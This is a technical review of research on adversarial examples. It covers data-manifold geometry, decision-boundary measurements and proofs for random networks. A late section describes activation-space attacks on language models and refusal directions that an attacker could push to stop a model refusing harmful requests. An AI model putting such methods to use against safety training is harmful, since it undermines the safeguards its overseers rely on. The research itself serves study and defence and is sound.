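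Photographs lie only approximately in a low-dimensional linear subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance and the other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%, so training does change the weights somewhat in those 2,856 directions. A curved surface can also extend into every dimension of the space even if its own dimension, m, is small, and then no part of the weights stays fixed during training. Melamed and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open problem.

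### Attacks along and off the surface

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that long training weakens this mechanism. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, further training keeps increasing its weights, and their direction approaches a combination of the training inputs. The frozen part becomes negligible in comparison. They accept that it still matters in practice, because training always stops at some point, but they propose another cause that persists however long training continues.

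In one model of low-dimensional data, the points form k clusters. Each cluster varies in the same m directions, but a random shift displaces it slightly in all d dimensions. Since every member of a cluster has the same shift and the same label, the shift helps to predict the label, and the network learns to use it. An attacker can add the shifts associated with the other label, which moves the input off the low-dimensional surface without making it resemble a member of the other class.

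Haldar and colleagues derived upper bounds on the perturbations needed when moving off the surface and when moving along it. When the shifts are as large as their assumptions allow, the off-surface l2 bound is proportional to √(d/(d − m)), as in the frozen-weight theorem, and levels off at about √(m/k). The l2 bound along the surface is of the same order. Under the l-infinity measure, the off-surface bound keeps falling, roughly like √(ln d/d), while the bound along the surface approaches a constant. High codimension therefore gives the attacker little advantage in the l2 size of the perturbation, but a growing advantage in how little each pixel has to change.

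They say that attacks along the surface would fool a person too. The bound does not guarantee this, because the cluster centres are about √(2m) apart and, with many clusters, a perturbation of √(m/k) along the surface covers only a small part of that distance.

In simulations with m = 100, the l2 size of the off-surface perturbation needed to fool the network fell as d rose and then levelled off, as predicted. Smaller starting weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly, which supports the second cause. In another simulation, with d fixed at 2,000, networks became more robust as m rose. This fits the codimension account, but the cluster centres also moved further apart as m rose, which would by itself make the classes easier to separate robustly.

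Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits. The borders carry no information and don't change the distances between images, yet networks trained on the padded digits were easier to fool. Robustness to l-infinity attacks also fell when the researchers raised the resolution of dog and church photographs from 64 to 320 pixels per side. This increased d 25-fold, but a neighbour-based estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8.

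Such experiments cannot separate the effect of codimension from that of ambient dimension. If m is about 20, the codimension d − m is almost equal to the ambient dimension d, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' argument about gradients predicts the same trend from d alone. The fall in robustness that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured at higher resolutions is ambiguous in the same way.

### Inserting constant pixels

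Adding constant pixels to an image can show which coordinates an attack uses. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread each CIFAR-10 photograph over a grid five times as wide and five times as high and filled the gaps with a constant, so only 4% of the coordinates belonged to the photograph. Accuracy without an attack rose from 90.47% to 95.63%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy fell to zero, but resetting the inserted pixels to their constant after the attack raised it to 86.25%.

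The experiment shows that a network can become very sensitive to coordinates that never varied in training. Bai and colleagues go further and conclude that the vulnerability comes almost entirely from the inserted dimensions. But the attacker did not know about the reset, so 86.25% is not the network's robust accuracy. The same type of network, trained on the original photographs, already scored only 0.01% under AutoAttack, so inserting dimensions could hardly have made it less robust.

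Bai and colleagues also found that the changes to the original pixels alone were enough to fool some networks. In these networks, the expansion factor equalled the stride (the number of pixels the first layer's filter moves at each step), and accuracy after the reset was at most 0.01%. They suggest that such networks learn the constant pattern less sharply because it always falls in the same position within the filter.

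### Adversarial examples on the surface

If codimension were the whole explanation, an attacker confined to the data surface should fail. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They built a dataset with a known surface by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. The attack could adjust only these transformations, so every image it produced was a valid letter. For handwritten digits, clothing and faces, they approximated the surface with a separate generative model for each class.

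The attack found adversarial examples on all four datasets, but they were much harder to find than unrestricted ones. On the real images, it made meaningful changes such as removing the tail of an 8. The learned surfaces are only approximate, and some of the generated images looked unrealistic, especially the faces. This problem does not affect the letters or the errors on the spheres themselves in the two-spheres model, where the codimension is only 1. Salvatore and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues' results as the reason codimension cannot be the full explanation.

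As Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, test error fell and attacks along the surface succeeded less often, but the success rate of unrestricted attacks barely changed unless the network had adversarial training. The codimension account would predict the second result, because more examples from the same surface add little information about the directions off it. Errors along the surface behaved like ordinary test errors, and training on them improved accuracy on ordinary images.

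The unrestricted examples also left the surface almost at right angles. As with the circles, this is weak evidence, because a random perturbation would do much the same. A letter's transformations have six degrees of freedom in a 784-dimensional space, so on average less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length would lie along the surface.

### Vulnerability that grows with intrinsic dimension

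A different line of work finds that data with more intrinsic dimensions are easier to attack, whatever the codimension. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use a measure called local intrinsic dimension. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of a given point, the local intrinsic dimension there is the limit, as r shrinks to zero, of

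r · F′(r) / F(r).

Local intrinsic dimensionality equals m for data spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface. It can vary from one image to another, unlike a single figure for a whole dataset.

Their theorem concerns the order of an input's neighbours. Take the k-th nearest training example and move the input a fraction of the way towards it. As the number of training examples grows, the fraction that is enough to make this example the nearest one, in expectation, approaches

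1 − (2k)^(−2/m),

provided the result is below one half. For the 100th neighbour, it is 0.33 when m = 26, 0.22 when m = 43, and 0.10 when m = 100. The fraction falls because the 100th neighbour is hardly further away than the first in high dimensions. Moving towards one neighbour shortens the distance to it directly, while most of the others lie in nearly perpendicular directions and stay about as far away.

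Amsaleg and colleagues checked the trend on up to a billion Gaussian points and on a billion real image descriptors with low to moderate intrinsic dimension. Only 22 of 10,000 test descriptors needed a larger move than the formula gives. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they perturbed neural-network features instead of pixels. Points with higher local dimension again needed smaller moves, although many were above the theoretical curve because the datasets were too small for the limit to apply. They conjecture that deep networks follow the same trend. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to search systems that rank images by similarity, but it also doesn't prove a theorem about deep networks.

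This result is consistent with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers, because changing which neighbour is closest changes the prediction only if the new neighbour has a different label. When the classes are separated and the training examples are dense enough, all of the nearest neighbours belong to the same class, so reordering them doesn't change the prediction.

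The difficulty is getting enough examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's grid construction needs m^(m/2) points to cover even a flat m-dimensional cube with side 2δ. For m = 26, the top of Pope and colleagues' range for CIFAR-10, the construction needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ points, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Low codimension would not reduce this number, because it depends only on m.

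## Measuring the class regions and boundaries of trained networks

Researchers can also examine trained networks without assuming anything about the data. Some measure the distance from an image to the decision boundary in many directions. Others try to measure the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class.

### Why flat pictures mislead

Pictures of decision boundaries are either projections or cross-sections. A projection maps the input space onto a plane, so a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 coordinates becomes a point with two. Paiton and colleagues point out that very different images can map to the same point, that projection distorts distances, and that an image can't be recovered from its point. If two images with different labels share a point, no line in the picture can separate them.

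A cross-section shows the class a network assigns to every point on one plane through the input space. Distances within it are exact, but what it shows depends on the plane chosen. By Fawzi and colleagues' rule for random subspaces, a flat boundary appears in a random plane through the image at about √(d/2) times its true distance, where d is the number of input dimensions. This factor is about 39 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 274 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. A plane chosen to contain the nearest error shows the true distance to it, but doesn't show how many other directions lead to nearby errors.

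### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues therefore measured the boundary in many directions around the same image.

1. Search for the shortest l2 perturbation that changes the label and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.
2. Search for the shortest one at right angles to the first.
3. Continue, keeping each new perturbation at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.

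They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, using two network architectures, each trained with and without adversarial examples. The table shows how many of the 100 images kept their correct label under a perturbation of a given l2 size. The figures come from their accuracy results, rescaled to count only these images, which every network classified correctly before perturbation.

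| l2 size | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Even in the tenth direction, a perturbation with an l2 size of 0.25 was enough to fool the ordinary network on 89 images. The size needed kept growing slowly in later directions. The perturbations became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction for the ordinary network, and from about the 20th for the adversarially trained one.

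The boundary was also close between these directions. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the subspace spanned by each image's perturbations. As the subspace gained dimensions, the average distance to the boundary along these directions rose smoothly and less than proportionally. They counted only directions that met the boundary at a valid image, and in some subspaces as few as 40% did so in the ordinary network and 60% in the adversarially trained one. The excluded directions probably met the boundary further away, so the averages may be somewhat too low. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Szegedy and colleagues' early idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

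They also show that the boundary is curved. In a linear classifier with ten classes, at most nine flat boundaries surround each class, and the directions perpendicular to them span at most nine dimensions. Once nine perturbations span those dimensions, no move perpendicular to all of them can change the label. The search found all 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image, so the boundary must bend around each image unless the search missed the shortest perturbations by a wide margin.

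The search stopped at 50 directions, only 1.6% of the 3,072 available, to limit computing time. On MNIST it found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits, because their pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1 and the boundary often lies outside the range of valid images.

### Measuring curvature

Paiton and colleagues measured how sharply the boundary bends near 50 of the images. They computed its principal curvatures, which are the amounts of bending along a set of perpendicular directions within the surface. At every point they examined, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It curved more near adversarial examples than midway between test images, and more in the directions their search had found than in random ones. This helps explain why Fawzi and colleagues' random two-dimensional slices looked so flat.

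Adversarial training also produced much less flattening in random subspaces. Training method affected curvature and distance far more than architecture or accuracy did. In the smaller architecture, adversarial training increased the variety of wrong labels near images from eight of the ten classes.

Paiton and colleagues say that earlier curvature formulas were wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues had an average error of exactly 1/(nr) in n dimensions, which is what n − 1 correct curvatures and one spurious zero would give. This formula is therefore sound apart from the zero, which hardly matters when n is 3,072. A 2019 formula by Moosavi-Dezfooli had average errors of 24 to 150 where the correct value was 1. The version tested left out a step that rescales the gradient to length 1.

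### Directions that fool two networks

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, made the first direct estimates of how many perpendicular directions lead to adversarial examples. They wanted to explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. If each network has many such directions, the directions for two networks are likely to overlap. For two fully connected MNIST networks, they found that the adversarial examples that fooled both spanned a 25-dimensional space.

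Their technique, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace, looks for mutually perpendicular directions that each have a substantial component along the gradient. If a flat boundary lies at distance r, a perturbation of size ε reaches it only if the cosine of its angle to the shortest path is at least r/ε. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/r)² of them can reach the boundary. An attacker allowed five times the minimum distance therefore has at most 25 such directions, even if the boundary is flat. The count depends on the size of the perturbations as well as the shape of the boundary.

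Paiton and colleagues found a flaw in the estimate of 25 dimensions. Before testing each perturbation, Tramèr and colleagues clipped the image's pixels to the valid range, which changes the perturbation's direction. Paiton and colleagues checked 100 images and found no pair of clipped perturbations still at right angles. Vectors need not be perpendicular to span 25 dimensions, so the estimate could still be right, but directions separated by smaller angles are weaker evidence for it.

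### Attacks confined to a few dimensions

Attackers who can see only a model's outputs have to estimate its gradient by trial and error, but they often succeed after exploring very few directions. One such attack, SimBA, changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of ImageNet photographs, about 1% of the total, and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

In a 2020 Cornell doctoral thesis, Guo analysed attacks confined to a random k-dimensional subspace, for Gaussian data and classifiers with flat or spherical boundaries. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) extended the analysis to other data, smooth nonlinear classifiers and subspaces chosen by the attacker. The analysis depends mainly on the alignment α, the fraction of the gradient's length that lies within the subspace. For a random subspace, α is about √(k/d), which again gives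 the √(d/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues.

Suppose a positive score f means one class, the gradient of f has length g at the input, and this gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance.

1. Moving a distance s in the best direction within the subspace lowers the score by at least sαg − Ks²/2.
2. If s is no more than αg/K, the second term is at most half of the first, so the score falls by at least sαg/2.
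3. The label therefore changes if f/g is at most αs/2.

A linear approximation puts the boundary at a distance of f/g. An attacker confined to a subspace with alignment α therefore needs to move at most 2/α times that distance, as long as the move is short enough for step 2 to apply.

In one example, the data are standard Gaussian and a flat boundary through the origin divides them in half. An attacker restricted to a random subspace of k = √d dimensions, with a perturbation of l2 size d^(1/4), can change the label of at least 68% of the points in one class. At d = 150,528, the subspace has 388 dimensions and the perturbation is about 5% as long as a typical input.

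An attacker who knows something about the gradients can use far fewer dimensions. Suppose the k directions in which the gradients are strongest account for 90% of the gradients' squared length, averaged over inputs. A theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues then implies that at least 87% of inputs have an alignment of at least 0.5. A random subspace would need about a quarter of all dimensions to reach that alignment. If k is 1, a single perturbation works on most images, which explains the "universal" perturbations that other researchers found by experiment.

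The proofs do not cover fully trained networks, but the predicted minimum success rates held in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including adversarially trained ones. Restricting the dimensions an attacker can change weakens l-infinity attacks more than l2 attacks. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) relates the success of projected gradient descent to ε(k/d)^(1/q), where q is 2 for l2 perturbations and 1 for l-infinity. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs an l-infinity perturbation 100 times as large, as expected from the linear argument, compared with 10 times for l2.

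### The set of inputs assigned to a class

The measurements so far start from individual images, whereas Salvatore and colleagues studied class regions as a whole. They define a class region, or "perceptual manifold", as the set of all inputs in the cube that the network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability. They propose that adversarial examples exist because these regions have far too many dimensions, so every image lies close to the region of every class.

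To sample a region, they start from an image whose coordinates are random numbers between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient to raise the probability of the class, reset any coordinate that leaves that range, and stop when the probability passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λ_d of the samples along their principal directions:

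(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

It equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest. The second method compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In m dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is μ^(−m), because a ball of radius r₂/μ has μ^(−m) times the volume of a ball of radius r₂. The probability that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is a quarter in two dimensions, but only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Fitting this formula to the samples gives an estimate of m, which is too low when m is large.

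| Network | d | Participation ratio, class region | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, class region | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | 250 | 10 | 150 | 24 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | not estimated | not estimated |
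| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional class regions. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. In the most robust networks, people could recognise a few of the samples from the lowest-dimensional regions. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, these were a horse, a dog and a deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise.

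### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain why more dimensions should bring a region closer. The region is a filled ellipsoid of dimension m with a random centre in the cube, and x is another random point. If R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the expected squared distance from x to the ellipsoid is about

(d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)².

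Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in d − m directions, so each of these adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from x to the ellipsoid. In the other m directions, x is typically √(m/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge contributes.

For d = 3,072 and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance in their simulation fell from about 500 when m was small to about 50 when m was 3,072. The formula gives only about 11 for m = 3,072 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which does not account for how much harder the short axes make the ellipsoid to reach.

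The model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is an l2 distance of 7.1, whereas the classification by Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network changed within 0.25 for 98 of 100 photographs. Dimension alone therefore doesn't explain most of why the boundary is so close to the photographs.

For robust networks, the measured distances can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error. They are distances to a region where the network assigns 90% probability to one chosen class, along whatever path the gradient takes. Reaching the lowest-dimensional regions took a squared distance of about 600 from noise and only slightly less from photographs. Yet even the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of images under perturbations of up to 8/255, which have a squared l2 size of at most about 3.

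### Dimension and volume

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks assign exponentially more images to a class than people do, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. But a set can have as many dimensions as the space that contains it and still have almost no volume. For example, if each pixel value in a cat photograph may rise or fall by up to one grey level, the resulting images fill a 3,072-dimensional cube whose volume is about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the whole image space.

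People would call every image in that small cube a cat, so the set of images that people accept as cats also has 3,072 dimensions. The figure of 10 describes a sample of photographs and the figure of 3,060 everything the network accepts, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between people and networks.

An input can have a probability above 90% for only one class, so the ten regions don't overlap and cover at most a tenth of the cube each, on average.

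A rule that classifies an image as "light" or "dark" from a single pixel resists small l-infinity perturbations at any d, even though its "light" region has nearly full dimension, with a participation ratio of about 3,071 when d is 3,072. Robustness therefore does not generally require low-dimensional regions, although it might for photographs.

### Whether the samples inherit the noise

The sampling method raises a more serious doubt. If an ordinary network's class regions lie very close to random noise, the search stops almost as soon as it starts, and the samples are still essentially the noise it started from. For N samples of pure noise, the participation ratio comes out at about

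d / (1 + d/N).

With a million samples, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly the values reported for the ordinary networks. The samples' other statistics also match those of noise, with nearly equal variance in every direction and no correlation between neighbouring pixels. CLIP gave the same dimension for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

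Other starting points would probably give a very different estimate of the same region's dimension. An imperceptible perturbation can move a photograph of a dog into an ordinary network's cat region. Photographs differ from one another by far more than such a perturbation, so samples made this way should have a participation ratio close to that of photographs. Salvatore and colleagues started some searches from photographs, but used them to compare distances, not to estimate dimension.

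This cannot explain the figure of 250 for the most robust networks, since those samples moved a long way and lost most of the noise's dimensions. But it suggests that the correlation may arise because distance determines the measured dimension, instead of the other way round. The further a search has to travel, the more it would replace the noise with patterns that the samples share, and the lower the measured dimension would be.

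The fixed threshold of 90% adds to the problem because it leaves out most photographs for robust networks and forces the search to go further. Robust networks typically give photographs a probability of 60% to 70% even when they are right, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold similarity score of 0.6. Photographs typically reach about 0.3 and noise about 0.25, so the sampled region contains few ordinary photographs, if any.

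The 18 networks differ in training data, architecture and method, and any of these could affect both dimension and robustness. None was trained to have low-dimensional regions. A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional regions and then measure their robust accuracy.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found the opposite trend by cutting through class regions with random flat subspaces. Two flat sheets in d-dimensional space generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least d. In a room, for example, two planes usually meet but two lines usually miss. The smallest random subspace that reliably meets a region therefore indicates the region's dimension. By this measure, networks that were more accurate, or more robust to corrupted images, had higher-dimensional regions. Both results can be true,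 since resistance to corruption is different from resistance to an attacker, but they show that the trend depends on the method and on the kind of robustness.

### Control over a language model's output

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) used language models to test whether vulnerability depends on the number of input dimensions an attacker controls relative to the number of output dimensions. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called activations. The experimenter can vary both the input and output dimensions with a language model, whereas an image classifier has thousands of inputs and few possible answers.

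The attack adds a vector to the activations of the first few tokens and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's most likely continuation is a chosen sequence of random tokens. Fort found that the longest sequence an attacker could force with a 50% success rate grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled. This maximum length halved when the attack used only a random half of the activations, and also when one vector had to work on two texts.

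To compare models, Fort counted bits. If a token has h activations of 16 bits each, the vocabulary has V tokens, and one attacked token controls κ output tokens, the number of input bits used per output bit is

χ = 16h / (κ · log₂V).

| Model | Parameters | Activations per token (h) | Output tokens controlled (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 29 |
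| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

Fort calls the last column surprisingly constant, and it does vary much less than the number of parameters. But three models with 2,048 activations per token range from 43 to 128 controlled tokens, so the number of dimensions only partly explains how many tokens can be controlled.

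Attackers can usually change a model's input text but not its activations. In the smallest Pythia model, forcing one output token by replacing input tokens took about eight replacements, so replacing a token is about 200 times less powerful than changing its activations. Measured in bits, replacing tokens is the more efficient attack, but only by a factor of 2.6. Fort concludes that turning inputs into tokens is a strong defence because it removes most of the dimensions an attacker could change. Models that accept images or retrieved documents as activations lose that protection.

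These experiments put no limit on the size of the added vector, so they measure how much an attacker can control, not how small a change is enough. A linear relation would also be expected if a model can use a fixed share of the information in its input, whether or not its boundaries lie close to ordinary inputs. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) treats the same ability as storage. It trains one input vector until a model can reproduce a whole text from it, and relates how much text fits to how predictable the text is for the model.

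### Directions and basins inside language models

Researchers often find a direction for a concept by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average activations on a contrasting set. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) finds that concepts separate more clearly in models with more activations per token. This makes the models easier to interpret, but it also gives an attacker a clearer direction in which to push the activations, for example to stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

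Refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of vectors made by adding non-negative amounts of several perpendicular vectors. The paper found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Five is small compared with thousands of activations, but an attacker could use other directions if a single one were blocked.

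Language models can also absorb changes to their activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, followed curves through activation space and examined how the model's layers transformed the points on them. Natural activations lay in distinct basins, regions whose points the layers pull together. Artificial activations with similar statistics did not behave this way. Pushing activations far enough to cross from one basin to another changed a model's output language more reliably than pushing them with a fixed strength.

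A basin that corrects typical disturbances could still have a nearby edge in a few directions, just as image classifiers tolerate random noise but fail under much smaller adversarial perturbations. Testing for this requires comparing worst-case changes with random changes of the same kind. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes this comparison on text given to GPT-2, an early language model. At each chosen position, one version of the text gets a token selected using the gradient to do the most damage, and the other gets a random token. The paper then compares the effects on the model's output and on the intrinsic dimension of its internal activations.

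## Proofs for networks with random weights

Proving anything about trained networks is hard because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that training produces. Theorists therefore study networks whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, as they usually are before training. They fix one input and calculate how likely a random network is to give a different answer for some nearby input. Because only the weights are random, these proofs need no assumption about how data are distributed, unlike the theorems about cubes, spheres and smooth generators.

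A random network has learnt nothing, but the sign of its output still assigns each input to one of two classes. An adversarial example is a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign (the prediction-change definition). Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that results about random networks matter because they can apply even when some other classifier is robust. They find these cases particularly interesting because people solve the same tasks without making such mistakes.

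### A random linear classifier

Suppose the score is w·x and w points in a random direction. The cosine of the angle between w and x is then about 1/√d, so the score is about |w||x|/√d. Moving along w changes the score by |w| per unit of distance, so its sign changes after a distance of about

|x| / √d.

Twice this distance is enough for 95% of random choices of w. For an image with a root-mean-square brightness of half the maximum, |x|/√d is 0.5 at every d. A perturbation of this length has a root-mean-square change of 2.3 grey levels when d = 3,072 and 0.33 when d = 150,528.

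The argument works because the score is tiny compared with |w||x|. Training can turn w towards the difference between the classes and make the score much larger, as happened with Tanay and Griffin's stretched digits.

### What a ReLU network must satisfy

For a nonlinear score f(x), let g be the length of its gradient at x. As in the analysis of attacks confined to a few dimensions, a linear approximation puts the boundary at distance r = |f(x)|/g, and a step of twice that length reverses the sign if the gradient changes by less than g/2 along the way. A proof therefore has to show that r is small compared with |x| and that the gradient is nearly constant over a step of that size. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

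f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

where each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random and the entries of each wᵢ have variance 1/d. If the input has length √d, every neuron receives a standard bell-curve number. As in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' derivation, only the squares survive averaging, so f(x)² and the squared length of the gradient both average 1/2. Hence r is typically about 1, while the input has length √d.

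The gradient changes only when a ReLU switches on or off. A step of length 1 changes a neuron's input by about 1/√d, so only neurons whose inputs were very close to zero can switch. The table shows the effect of such a step in a wide network when the direction is perpendicular to x and chosen without knowledge of the weights.

| d | Step as a share of the input's length | ReLUs that switch | Change in the gradient, relative to its length |
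|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 15% |
| 3,072 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 150,528 | 0.26% | 0.08% | 4% |

An attacker perturbs the input along the gradient, which depends on the weights. Much of the difficulty in the proofs comes from this dependence.

### Shrinking layers and the single gradient step

Daniely and Schacham avoided the problem by proving only that the gradient stays long near the input, even if its direction changes. Their theorem covers ReLU networks in which each layer is a vanishing fraction of the size of the one before. A random matrix that maps many coordinates to few sends the inputs of length at most 1 to a set that contains a ball of fixed radius. This still holds after removing the columns for inactive neurons, as long as a fixed share of the columns remains. The gradient is a product of such matrices, so its length is at least a constant everywhere within a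 distance of about √(ln d) of the input.

An attacker who follows the gradient in tiny steps over a distance of |x|/√d, up to logarithmic factors, lowers the score by more than its starting value. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that this holds even if the layers do not get narrower with depth.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues removed that restriction for networks with one hidden layer and proved that one step is enough. Because the attacker chooses the direction, they bounded the change in the gradient at all nearby points at once, by checking a fine grid of points and directions and adding up the probabilities of failure. A wider network needs a finer grid, so the proof limits the width. A ReLU network must have more than about d(ln d)² neurons but fewer than exp(d^0.24).

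A width can satisfy both conditions only when d is very large. If the theorem's unspecified constants were 1, d would have to exceed about two million. The calculation in the table suggests that networks become nearly linear at much smaller d, so the conditions probably reflect the method of proof.

For ReLU networks, the proof also works if the attacker replaces the gradient with the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all neurons. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so the same perturbation, either added or subtracted, can work for most inputs. This is a simple model of the universal perturbations that experimenters have found in trained networks.

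### Deeper networks and networks of any width

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The layers may shrink or grow, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. A grid over a ball in a high-dimensional space needs a huge number of points, so they placed their grids at bottlenecks, which are layers narrower than all the earlier ones. After a bottleneck, the image of the ball has at most as many dimensions as the bottleneck has neurons.

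The perturbation is still of order |x|/√d, but the constant in front grows exponentially with the number of layers. The conditions are also far stricter than for one hidden layer. The proof requires the width of every layer, including the input, to exceed a power of the logarithm of the largest width, where the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Applied to a network with one hidden layer, with the remaining constant set to 1, this condition requires an input with more than 10⁷⁸⁰ coordinates.

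These proofs need some limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues proved that when the number of layers grows like a suitable power of d, then with constant probability a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples because its score never changes sign. The function becomes almost constant because each random layer makes different inputs more alike. If two inputs are at right angles, the cosine between them is about 0.32 after one wide ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 with depth.

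The limits on width left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that they are not. Their theorem has no upper limit on width and also covers the random functions that networks approach as their width goes to infinity. It allows almost any activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction.

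1. Fix x. Which neurons are active, and how strongly each responds, depends only on the n numbers wᵢ·x.
2. The parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are independent of those numbers, so one can treat them as fresh random draws.
3. The gradient is therefore a small multiple of x plus a perpendicular vector in a uniformly random direction, with a length that is easy to calculate.
4. Applying the same separation to the shifted input gives the joint distribution of the scores before and after the step. The difference between them is large enough to reverse the sign.

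The proof for deeper networks repeats the separation layer by layer. Isoperimetry alone guarantees that a classifier of any depth has adversarial examples if it assigns each sign to a fair share of evenly spread inputs. But a single gradient step might miss them, because random functions become rougher as layers are added.

### Convolutional networks and the group of rotations

The theorems above concern networks in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the results to convolutional networks with a much shorter proof. Suppose the input has q positions with c numbers (channels) at each, so d = qc. A convolutional layer applies the same random weights at every position.

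The proof uses the rotations of c-dimensional space. Each rotation is a c × c matrix that preserves lengths and does not mirror the space. The distance between two rotations is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. Rotations have concentration of measure, which means that if a set contains at least half of all rotations, all but a fraction exp(−(c − 2)t²/32) of rotations lie within distance t of the set. In the simplest case, every activation function is odd, so reversing the sign of a neuron's input reverses the sign of its output.

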